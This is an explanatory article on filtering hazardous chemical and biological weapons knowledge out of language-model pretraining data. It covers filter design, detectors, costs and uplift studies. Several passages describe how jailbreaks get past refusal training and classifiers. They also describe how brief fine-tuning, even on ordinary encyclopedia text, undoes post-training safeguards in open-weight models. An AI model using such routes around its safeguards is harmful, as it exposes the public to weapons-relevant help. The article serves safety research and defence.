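# Filtering pretraining data to prevent hazardous capabilities in AI models

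## What hazard filtering is and why developers consider it

Hazard filtering means finding text about weapons and attacks in an AI model's training data and keeping the model from learning it. The text mostly concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and sometimes cyberattacks. A filter can remove a whole document or only the hazardous words. Filtering acts before the model has the knowledge, unlike more familiar safeguards such as teaching a chatbot to refuse. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), most of the leading laboratories use some basic form of filtering. The first detailed public measurements of how well it works date only from August 2025.

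### From raw text to a released model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set most of them during pretraining, when they run the model over an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody chooses which facts the model learns in this process. Encoding some virology in the weights helps the model predict the next word of a virology paper, so it learns virology along with grammar and other knowledge that improves its predictions.

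Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage called annealing, or midtraining, in which they raise the share of high-quality and specialised text. For example, in *Deep Ignorance*, a study of hazard filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens in the annealing stage. A hazard filter has to cover both stages, since specialised text tends to contain more technical detail.

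Post-training comes next and uses far less data. Developers teach the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. This stage adds fairly little knowledge. Rathi and Radford describe it as drawing out capabilities the model learned in pretraining and putting them in a form people can use.

The developer then releases the model in one of two ways. The first is to offer access through an interface. Users send text to the model and receive text back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor the traffic, block some of it, or switch the model off. The second is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them, run them privately and change them. One common change is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller dataset. The developer cannot recall copies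 of the weights after an open-weight release.

### Keeping knowledge out, removing it, hiding it

If a pretraining corpus contains a passage that would help someone make a weapon, the developer can deal with it before the model learns it, after the model learns it, or only when a user asks for that information.

The most common approach is to hide a model's hazardous knowledge from users. In refusal training, developers fine-tune the model to decline hazardous questions. They may also use classifiers, small models that score text for hazardousness, to block dangerous prompts before they reach the model and dangerous answers before they reach the user. The knowledge stays in the model's weights, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around the refusal training or the classifiers.

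Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model's weights. RMU, a well-known method from 2024, fine-tunes the model so that its internal activity on hazardous text lines up with a random direction, while its activity on harmless text stays close to what it was. When this works, it disrupts the model's handling of the hazardous topic without affecting its other abilities.

Filtering removes hazardous text before the model trains on it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed a related method called GRAM in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It steers what the model learns from hazardous text into small separate modules, which the developer can switch off for the general public and leave on for vetted users. In labelling, a weaker alternative, the developer marks undesirable text with a special token but still trains on it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues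 (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, point out that a model trained this way still acquires the knowledge, so a jailbreak may still draw it out of the model.

Researchers do not all classify these safeguards the same way. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, group refusal training with unlearning, because both follow pretraining, and put classifiers that restrict access in a separate category. The classification makes little difference to an attacker, because in each case the model learned the hazardous material at some point.

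### Why published weights weaken the other safeguards

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs that run around the model. Refusal training and unlearning change the weights themselves, but anyone who has the weights can keep training them. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer, consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods. The attacker may not need hazardous data. EleutherAI, the research group that led the study, reports in its plain-language account, *Deep Ignorance*, that the post-training safeguards broke down after fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles.

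Jain and colleagues offered a likely reason in a 2023 paper, which O'Brien and colleagues quote at the start of their own. On this account, fine-tuning mostly adds a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model, and a little more fine-tuning removes it. If so, better post-training methods may delay the recovery of those capabilities without preventing it.

This matters more because open-weight models are months, not years, behind closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked back to the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one.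 The average difference in score was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Later figures are similar. Raschka (2026) used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026 and the best American one 177 days behind. For cyber skills, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier internal tests, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives 6 to 7 months as of October.

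All of these may be too short. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their strongest systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But doubling four months gives eight. A capability that a closed developer guards with classifiers this winter could plausibly be downloadable, with no classifiers, by the autumn. (None of these indices measures weapons knowledge as such, so the lag there could be different.)

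Developers who never publish their weights also have reasons to filter. Jailbreaks work on closed models, and Chen and colleagues write that hazardous content is hard to remove through unlearning without damaging a model's other abilities. EleutherAI suggests that filtering could also let a provider offer the same model to everyone but give only trusted users access to a connected database of dual-use literature, which is useful for both legitimate work and making weapons.

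### The hypothesis under test

O'Brien and colleagues expect that if a model cannot learn unsafe knowledge during pretraining, an attacker will have a much harder time getting harmful behaviour out of it later. Precise technical facts should be hard to get out of a model that never saw them, because a jailbreak can defeat a refusal but cannot supply a missing fact.

Filtering is meant to make hazardous capabilities difficult to add later, but some descriptions imply that it makes this impossible. The University of Oxford's press release *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* quotes one of the study's lead authors as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This is an overstatement, because the study's filtered models did improve on the hazard test when the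 team fine-tuned them on the missing material, though much more slowly than models with other safeguards. EleutherAI is more careful. It claims that filtering makes models resistant to tampering, but expects that enough good data would defeat the filter, and hopes to stop people who lack such data.

Computing costs are a poor barrier to restoring filtered knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full fine-tuning attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter filtered model costs about 50 dollars in rented hardware, if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. The main obstacle filtering adds is therefore the need to find, understand and assemble the removed literature. That would be a serious obstacle for some people, but not for a trained virologist with library access.

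The hypothesis also assumes that the facts are absent. Filters miss some text, and models can learn a surprising amount from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early model trained on English documents, showed some basic French because stray French phrases had remained in the text. A model might also work out a removed fact from harmless ones, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as an open question. A user can also paste the missing text into the prompt, where a filtered model can read it much as an ordinary one does.

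### The measures

Testing any of this takes two sets of numbers, one for the filter and one for the model it produces.

Take an invented corpus of 100,000 documents, 100 of them truly hazardous. A filter flags 400 documents, and 80 of those are hazardous.

| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of the hazardous documents that the filter catches | 80 of 100, or 80% |
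| Precision | share of the flagged documents that are hazardous | 80 of 400, or 20% |
| False positive rate | share of the harmless documents that the filter flags | 320 of 99,900, or 0.3% |

The 20 hazardous documents that the filter misses are the leakage. A filter can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision, because hazardous text is so rare. Here the filter wrongly flags only three in every thousand harmless documents, yet four-fifths of the documents it removes are harmless. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum. The F1 score in this example is 0.32, and a perfect filter would score 1.

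The basic measure of the model's performance is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in a test text. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4). At a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. A lower loss means better prediction, so a good hazard filter should leave the model with a high loss on the target domain (the knowledge to be removed) and an unchanged loss on the retained domains.

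Raw loss is awkward to compare across fields, because each further reduction takes more computing than the one before. A gap of 0.1 can be trivial early in training and expensive late. Roland and colleagues therefore convert loss into compute. They train a baseline model on everything, fit a smooth curve to its loss on a given field as training proceeds, and read the curve backwards to find when the baseline had the same loss as the filtered model:

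compute ratio = (baseline training needed to reach the filtered model's loss) ÷ (baseline training needed to reach the baseline's own final loss)

A compute ratio of 0.01 in a field means that the filtered model does as well there as an unfiltered one trained with 1% of the compute. The ideal is 0 on the target domain and at least 1 on retained domains. Rathi and Radford report the inverse of this kind of ratio, a slowdown, which they estimate by comparing baselines of different sizes. They filtered out medical text as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge. In their largest models, removing whole documents produced a slowdown of about 30 times and removing individual tokens produced one of over 7,000 times, equivalent to ratios of roughly 0.03 and 0.00014.

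The ratio seldom reaches 0 even with a perfect filter, because models learn some of the same material from related text. In a toy experiment with children's stories, Roland and colleagues withheld every story about deadlines and still measured a ratio of 0.65 on that topic, since other children's stories use most of the same words. Weapons-related science also overlaps with ordinary science, though presumably less, so a middling ratio could mean either that the filter missed some hazardous text or that the remaining text covers similar material.

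### Where the idea came from

Researchers first filtered training data for toxicity. Studies from 2019 on found that models trained on less toxic text produced less of it, but were harder to teach how to respond when a user brought it up. To filter for dangerous knowledge, researchers needed a way to test for that knowledge without publishing it, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) provided one in 2024. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are closely related to hazardous knowledge but not hazardous themselves. The biology part has about 1,200 questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25%, and it came with thousands of labelled papers that others could use to train a classifier. Researchers mostly used WMDP to test unlearning. Some companies reported that they filtered pretraining data for safety, but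 EleutherAI complained that none described the method, the amount removed or the measured effect. EleutherAI attributes the lack of public research to the cost of pretraining, which kept most academics out, and to commercial secrecy and fear of copyright suits, which kept companies from sharing details. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each published comparisons of models trained from scratch with and without hazardous text. Both found that filtering lowered WMDP scores with little loss of other capabilities.

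## Deciding which content counts as hazardous

Before developers can filter out hazardous content, they have to decide what harm they want to prevent, who might cause it, and which documents would help that person. A filter for "text about weapons" would remove newspaper reports and school history books but miss ordinary-looking laboratory writing that would help someone grow a dangerous virus.

### From a threat to a rule

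The first step is to name an actor and a harm. Chen and colleagues name people "with basic technical backgrounds" who might use CBRN information to develop weapons of mass destruction. The choice of actor affects which text the filter removes, because a trained virologist already has much more of the necessary knowledge than a philosophy graduate does.

The next step is to list what the actor cannot yet do. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ranks laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Pipetting and other manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Running a protocol in order and recognising common failures each take weeks to months. Adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years.

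The developer then asks which of these gaps written text could fill. People hardly gain muscle memory from reading, so deleting documents does little to withhold it. Fixes for common failures appear in print, and a model can learn them. Jia and colleagues also describe "weak" tacit knowledge, meaning expert judgement that someone could write down but is often hard to find in practice. A document containing such judgement would be a strong candidate for removal if it concerns a dangerous agent.

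That condition keeps the list manageable. Sterile technique would help an attacker, but it also helps every biology student. A workable rule therefore asks whether the text fills a gap the actor has, and whether it is specific enough to the harm that legitimate users would lose little. For a biological filter aimed at someone with basic technical training, rules of that kind might look like this (other fields need their own categories):

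| Text | Illustrative rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook virology, such as how viruses enter cells | Keep | Most of biology depends on it, and it is far from a working weapon |
| History of a state weapons programme | Keep the politics, dates and consequences; remove production details | Only the production details fill a technical gap |
| News of an attack or an outbreak | Keep, unless the report reproduces technical instructions | Readers need to know what happened, and few reports explain how to repeat it |
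| Safety guidance on symptoms, protective equipment and decontamination | Keep | It protects people and gives an attacker little |
| Research on making a dangerous pathogen spread more easily | Remove the methods and the specific findings | It supplies rare, specialised knowledge close to the harm |

O'Brien and colleagues warn that drawing a boundary around hazardous content usually creates grey areas that people can exploit, because harm depends on context. For example, a paragraph on how long a virus survives in air could help a hospital plan its ventilation or help an attacker plan a release. People also disagree about who should have the authority to decide such cases.

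### Putting the definition into a usable form

Some developers write their rules as a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden categories. Chen and colleagues gave a language model a constitution about CBRN weapons and told it to flag documents that broke its rules. They also tried a second version focused on a different aspect of the subject. A developer can change one category in a constitution without relabelling thousands of texts, and if it publishes the document, outsiders can read and criticise it.

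General rules are difficult to apply because they need interpretation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the model with the constitution sorted synthetic documents better than the other methods. But when they used it as a second check on real pretraining text, a model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. They suggest that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, and that a classifier learns it better from labelled examples. They also note that real documents may differ from the synthetic ones, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

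Specialists can define hazardous content by example, sorting real documents into hazardous and harmless so that a classifier can learn the difference. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier on 198,184 documents, with expert labels for the biology and a language model's labels for general text. Examples can convey judgements that experts find hard to put into words. But labels don't record the experts' reasons, so they give the developer no principle for classifying a new technique or settling a disagreement between specialists about a paper.

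A developer can also use an existing benchmark to define hazardous content. Hazardous text then means, in effect, text that helps a model answer the benchmark's questions. O'Brien and colleagues write that real deployments need precise boundaries, but that they "do not confront this challenge" and instead used performance on the biology part of the WMDP benchmark.

### When the benchmark becomes the definition

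This was a reasonable choice for a first experiment, since it gave the team a public target that other researchers already used. But WMDP tests only neighbouring knowledge, so a score at chance shows only that the filter removed that knowledge. Whether it also removed the hazardous knowledge depends on the two appearing in the same documents, which is plausible but cannot be confirmed from the score.

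The borrowed definition is also broad. The biology questions cover six topics: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics (building or altering a virus from its genetic sequence), enhanced pandemic pathogens, viral vectors, and wider access to these techniques. One sample question is about which viral vector transfers genes efficiently, and this is standard knowledge in gene therapy.

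In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) give a rough idea of how much harmless text such a definition can include. They scored sentences in the biology papers that accompany WMDP for hazard and set a threshold at the level of their own hazardous questions. Only 40.5% of the corpus reached it. The exact percentage means little because the score is crude, measuring how much more closely a sentence resembles one group of keywords than another. But a filter that treats every paper in that corpus as hazardous probably removes a lot of ordinary biology.

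In other ways the benchmark is too narrow. It tests whether a model can recall facts, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that biological risk may also depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images or using software tools. Models can also score well without recalling the facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above chance. To reduce this problem, they discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

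Another problem is circularity, because a filter and its evaluation can depend on the same benchmark. O'Brien and colleagues drew their keyword list from the WMDP papers, tested the finished models on WMDP questions, and used the same papers as training text when they tried to restore the missing knowledge. If WMDP leaves out a dangerous topic, all three stages would leave it out too. Chen and colleagues have a milder version of the problem. They had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they made hazardous ones by having a model answer WMDP questions, and later tested the filtered models on WMDP. A second test, written by people who did not help define the filter, would help.

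### Whether public text is worth removing

Developers collect most pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can search for the text a filter removes, so a sceptic can fairly ask what filtering achieves. O'Brien and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They write that a model probably adds little when an attacker can connect it to a search tool that finds the hazardous text, because the attacker could use the tool directly.

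Finding a document is only part of the work, because the relevant facts may be scattered over dozens of papers written for specialists. A model can gather these facts, explain them to a beginner, and suggest why an experiment failed.

Researchers can test this by giving some people the internet and others the internet plus language models. The difference in performance is called uplift.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for work done at a computer. Novices answered biology questions and completed design and coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, although the experts had just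 15 to 30 minutes per question. The groups were small. Ten people had no science background and alternated between the two conditions, and 47 had science backgrounds and programming experience. Even so, the gap is large enough to count against the claim that a search engine would help novices just as much.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) then tested whether such models could help beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched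 off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without instruction on five tasks that together imitate reverse genetics, using a virus common in gene therapy.

The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups did worse than expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 specialists and practised forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. According to Hong and colleagues, those surveyed predicted completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without.

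With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with these success rates would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. Other results suggest some benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis done after the trial pooled all five tasks and estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So a modest benefit is likely, no benefit is possible, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

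The trial supports few conclusions beyond that. It included no trained biologists, who could write better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find, and their work was split into separate tasks. They could not ask other people for help or study at home. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

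The trial also tested models from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA assembly task, where participants had to choose the right fragments before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the correct fragments, but many of them had requested several and used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Some failures that looked like poor laboratory technique may therefore have been due to bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions. This is evidence that the advice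 has improved, but a new trial would be needed to show whether it leads to better laboratory work.

A filter cannot remove more help than the unfiltered model would have given, and in the laboratory trial the model gave little. The clearest help was with growing cells, a routine skill, and any sensible rule would leave text about it in the corpus. A hazard filter would therefore probably have changed the result very little. Filtering would be more useful against the specialised questions in Zhang and colleagues' study, where models made a large difference and other people have less need for the relevant text.

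The public-availability argument is therefore strongest against removing well-known facts. A fact that appears on thousands of web pages is easy to look up and hard to filter out completely, and removing it makes the model less useful to ordinary users. The argument is much weaker against removing a rare account of why a difficult procedure fails, even if that account is in a free journal. Public availability works better as one factor in the filtering rules than as an exemption from them.

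### A vaccine paper under different definitions

Suppose a paper tests a vaccine against a mild poultry virus that cannot infect people. The introduction describes farmers' losses, the methods section explains how the team grew and inactivated the virus, and the results report antibody levels. Under the rules above, the whole paper stays in the training data because the virus could not be used to cause the harm the developer named and the methods for growing it are routine.

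Suppose the virus is one that the developer has listed as a potential weapon. The introduction and the antibody results would still be of almost no use to an attacker, but the methods section may contain details specific to that virus, such as how to get a high yield or avoid a common failure. Such details would give someone with basic training knowledge they lack, so under the rules the developer would remove those passages and keep the rest.

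Whether a real filter reaches the same answer depends on the form of its definition. If a constitution permits vaccine research and forbids instructions for producing listed agents, the second paper falls under both rules, and the constitution has to state which takes priority. If a corpus has one label per document, the labeller must either discard the antibody results along with the production details or keep both. The stricter of O'Brien and colleagues' filters would probably remove both papers, because it discards any document with two or more terms from its list, and "pathogen" is one of them. Their weaker filter sends such documents in the annealing data to a classifier, which might keep the poultry paper.

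## Detecting hazardous text with keyword lists, classifiers and language-model judges

A detector scores each document or token by how hazardous it is likely to be, and the filter removes anything that scores above a chosen threshold. The main practical limit is the computation needed to score so much text. O'Brien and colleagues had to check about 410 million web documents before training one fairly small model.

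If the detector is itself a neural network, its cost is easy to estimate. Running a model with P parameters over D tokens takes about 2PD arithmetic operations, while training it on them takes about 6PD. For a detector that processes the whole corpus once, this gives:

detection cost ÷ training cost ≈ detector's parameters ÷ (3 × trained model's parameters)

Running a 395-million-parameter detector over the whole pretraining corpus would add about 2% to the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter detector would need more than three times as much compute as the training. Developers therefore tend to run detectors that need little compute over the whole corpus and use more compute-intensive ones on only a small part of it.

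### Keyword lists

A keyword list, or blocklist, uses the least compute of any detector. A program searches each document for the listed terms and counts the matches, without a neural network.

O'Brien and colleagues automated the choice of terms with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They built the list from 15,231 of the 24,453 biology papers that accompany WMDP as examples of knowledge to remove. From each paper, Llama extracted scientific terms that were unlikely to appear in ordinary text, then checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. The team then compared these papers with general biology papers and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the WMDP papers, which left 6,178 terms.

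A 40% cut-off lets in terms that are more common in general biology than in the WMDP papers. A random sample of the list includes "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "memory B cells". A document must contain two terms to be flagged, so a passing mention of one is not enough.

Chen and colleagues listed CBRN-related names that call for extra caution and measured their density in each document instead of using a fixed count. If a 10,000-word history of medicine and a 100-word forum post each contain three listed names, a two-term rule flags both. A density rule can keep the history, because the density is 0.03% there and 3% in the post. But it would also keep a 10,000-word thesis with one hazardous page, which a two-term rule could catch.

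Both rules ignore meaning, so they can flag harmless text. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which could belong to virology or to computer security depending on the words around it. The rules can also miss text that describes a dangerous technique without using any of the listed terms. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, argues that keyword matching is better suited to removing specific facts or events, while filters that use a model can also remove abstract ideas.

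Losing harmless text is an old problem in cleaning web data. Rathi and Radford cite 2021 work by Dodge and colleagues, who found that unwanted words often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that discards whole documents also discards harmless text.

On O'Brien and colleagues' test documents, the blocklist had 98% recall and 58% precision. When they added web documents to the test, recall stayed at 98% but precision fell to 44%.

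The recall figure is a poor guide to performance on the open web. The hazardous test papers come from the same collection as the papers used to build the blocklist. The team also tested versions of the papers rewritten as articles, lectures and exams, but the prompts for the articles and lectures asked for all technical terminology to be kept, so a keyword search would still find them. The blocklist had already flagged the web documents in the test, so none of them could count as a miss. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure their filters' accuracy on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult.

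Llama judged about 75,000 of the web documents that the blocklist flagged and labelled 8,538 of them as hazardous. If that sample was representative, the blocklist's precision on web documents was about 11% by Llama's judgement, even though Llama was instructed to count borderline text as hazardous.

### Classifiers trained on examples

A classifier trained on labelled documents can combine many weak clues instead of looking for fixed terms. The simplest one that Chen and colleagues tried was fastText. It learns a set of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages them over the document and turns the average into a score. This takes orders of magnitude less compute than running even a small language model. But averaging discards most of the word order, so "the vaccine stopped the outbreak" and "the outbreak stopped the vaccine" get nearly the same score. A short hazardous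 passage in a long document can also have too little effect on the average to be detected.

An encoder is a neural network that interprets each word using the text on both sides of it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with 395 million parameters. It did better than two older encoders, probably because it can take in 8,192 tokens at once. They split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. One hazardous page is therefore enough to flag a long thesis, but a long harmless document is also more likely to be flagged by mistake.

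A classifier trained only on scientific papers might miss the same knowledge in a news article or a lecture. The original documents, which already had labels, were nearly all scientific papers, so the team added other kinds of text. Of the 198,184 training documents, 74,272 were originals, 64,376 were rewrites by a language model, and 59,536 were web documents that Llama had labelled.

The classifier still removed a lot of harmless text. Random samples of what it removed include an article on oil prices that mentions a coronavirus variant, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a discussion among programmers about protecting compiled code. It also removed some translation exercises, possibly because it was trained only on English. These errors are partly due to the threshold, which the team set very low because they preferred removing too much to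 removing too little.

### Holdout loss

Holdout loss is a way of detecting hazardous text by comparing two language models' predictions. Chen and colleagues made a "canary" model that specialised in hazardous text, either by fine-tuning a base model on hazardous documents or by putting such documents in a model's prompt. They then measured how well the base model and the canary each predicted a new document:

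hazard score = base model's loss − canary model's loss

The canary predicts text that resembles its hazardous examples better than the base model does, so that text gets a high score. If the base model has a loss of 2.9 on a hazardous passage and the canary has a loss of 2.3, the score is 2.9 − 2.3 = 0.6. On a cake recipe, both models might have a loss of 2.1, for a score of 0. The subtraction is necessary because the canary's loss is lower on the recipe than on the passage, so that loss alone would make the recipe look more hazardous.

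This approach needs no harmless examples, but it is expensive to run because both models have to process every document, and Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model. The developer also has to create and secure a model that specialises in hazardous text. The canary may also learn the style of its examples along with their content. If they are all journal articles, a harmless article in the same format could score too high. *Surprise Masking* (2026) applies a related idea to private data, using model likelihoods to choose which tokens to leave out of the training signal.

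### Language-model judges and Anthropic's comparison

A language-model judge works from a prompt that contains the rules and the document, and it needs no training of its own. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, gave Llama a prompt with a list of several categories and the instruction that matching one was enough. A judge can consider context, but it is expensive and sensitive to wording.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge with a constitution, did best on Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on labelled documents came second with 0.94. They left the list of names out of this test because it covers only some kinds of harm. Sonnet had also written the harmless test documents, by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. A "helpful-only" version of Sonnet, without the usual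 training to refuse, had written the hazardous ones.

Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the small classifier was run over everything instead, with either the list of names or the judge added in some tests. The list flagged documents independently of the classifier but brought no consistent improvement, probably because the classifier already caught most of those documents. Adding the judge as a second step made the filter slightly worse.

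One proposed explanation, the difference between synthetic and real documents, is an example of distribution shift, in which a detector is used on different text than it was tested on. The synthetic documents were tidy answers to exam questions, each on a single topic. A real web page may have one relevant paragraph among menus, advertisements and readers' comments, and a real paper may describe a dangerous method without mentioning weapons. The judge was also grading text written by the same model or a closely related one, which may have made the test easier.

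Distribution shift could explain why the combination did worse than the classifier alone. If the judge's role was to confirm what the classifier flagged, it could only return documents to the training data, and every hazardous document it wrongly cleared would have lowered the filter's recall. It is harder to explain why a model trained on the combination's filtered data would do better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. This may be noise, since Chen and colleagues describe the increase as slight and their scores have a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

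The proportion of hazardous text also differs between test sets and web data. A detector that catches 96% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones would have an F1 score of 0.96 on a test set with equal numbers of each. In a million web documents, 1,000 of them hazardous, the same detector would catch 960 hazardous documents and wrongly flag 39,960 harmless ones, so its precision would be 2.3%.

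Precision can be just as low in practice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ran a general safety classifier over a large sample of web text and checked 975 documents that the classifier had rated as severely harmful. Only 2.7% were severely harmful, and 61% were benign. Typical mistakes included domain ownership records, search-engine spam, source code, and safety data sheets. A filter for chemical weapons could easily flag safety data sheets too, since they describe the dangers of toxic substances. The project could tolerate low precision because it added commentary to flagged documents instead of deleting them. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it gives no estimate of how much harmful text the classifier missed.

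### The Deep Ignorance cascade

A cascade uses a detector that takes little compute to decide which documents to check with one that needs more. O'Brien and colleagues ran their blocklist over every document, then ran the ModernBERT classifier over the documents it flagged. The blocklist flagged 8.42% of documents in the pretraining data and 9.36% in the annealing data. The classifier cleared almost half of the flagged annealing documents, so the cascade removed 4.96% of the documents in that dataset.

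The cascade removes a document only if both the blocklist and the classifier flag it. Its recall is therefore the blocklist's recall multiplied by the classifier's recall on the hazardous documents that the blocklist flags. If these were 98% and 95%, the cascade would catch 93% of hazardous documents. Documents that the blocklist misses never reach the classifier, so improving the classifier cannot catch them. The blocklist therefore needs high recall but can have poor precision.

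The team did not use the classifier everywhere. In the main experiments, both of their filters used the blocklist alone on the pretraining data, and only the weaker filter added the classifier, for the annealing data. They also trained models with the full cascade at both stages. The detection work for that version took 0.83% as many operations as training the model:

| Task | Operations | Share of training compute |
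|---|---|---|
| Collecting labels from Llama | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 0.14% |
| Generating synthetic documents | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 0.42% |
| Training the classifier | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Running it on flagged pretraining documents | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 0.22% |
| Running it on flagged annealing documents | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 0.02% |
| Total | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 0.83% |

More than two-thirds of the total went to preparing the classifier. A developer with a larger corpus would not need to repeat much of that work, so the percentage should fall for larger models.

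However, counting operations understates the processor time that filtering takes, perhaps because small classifiers make poor use of powerful hardware. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours if all of them were in use throughout. Training one model took about 15,600 processor-hours, so filtering took almost a fifth as much processor time as a training run. That is still modest, because the developer filters each corpus only once and can train any number of models on the result.

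### Scoring individual tokens

Rathi and Radford score tokens instead of documents, so that a filter can remove a hazardous phrase and keep the harmless text around it. Token labels are much scarcer than document labels, so they used a sparse autoencoder to produce the labels for training their token classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as health or pharmaceutical research.

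The labelling of medical text, their stand-in for hazardous text, went as follows:

1. They took an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. One language model described each feature in words and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, they had 600.
2. They marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were far more active than usual, by four standard deviations or more.
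3. They also marked any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified.

The second step requires two features because some are very broad, such as a general health feature that might respond to ordinary biochemistry. The third step extends the label from single words to phrases. In "insert the catheter", for example, it can mark all three words, while a keyword approach would mark only "catheter".

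Running a 9-billion-parameter model and its autoencoder over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so Rathi and Radford labelled 128,000 documents and used 8.2 million tokens from them, half of those tokens medical, to train a linear probe. The probe converts a weighted sum of a model's internal activity at each token into a probability.

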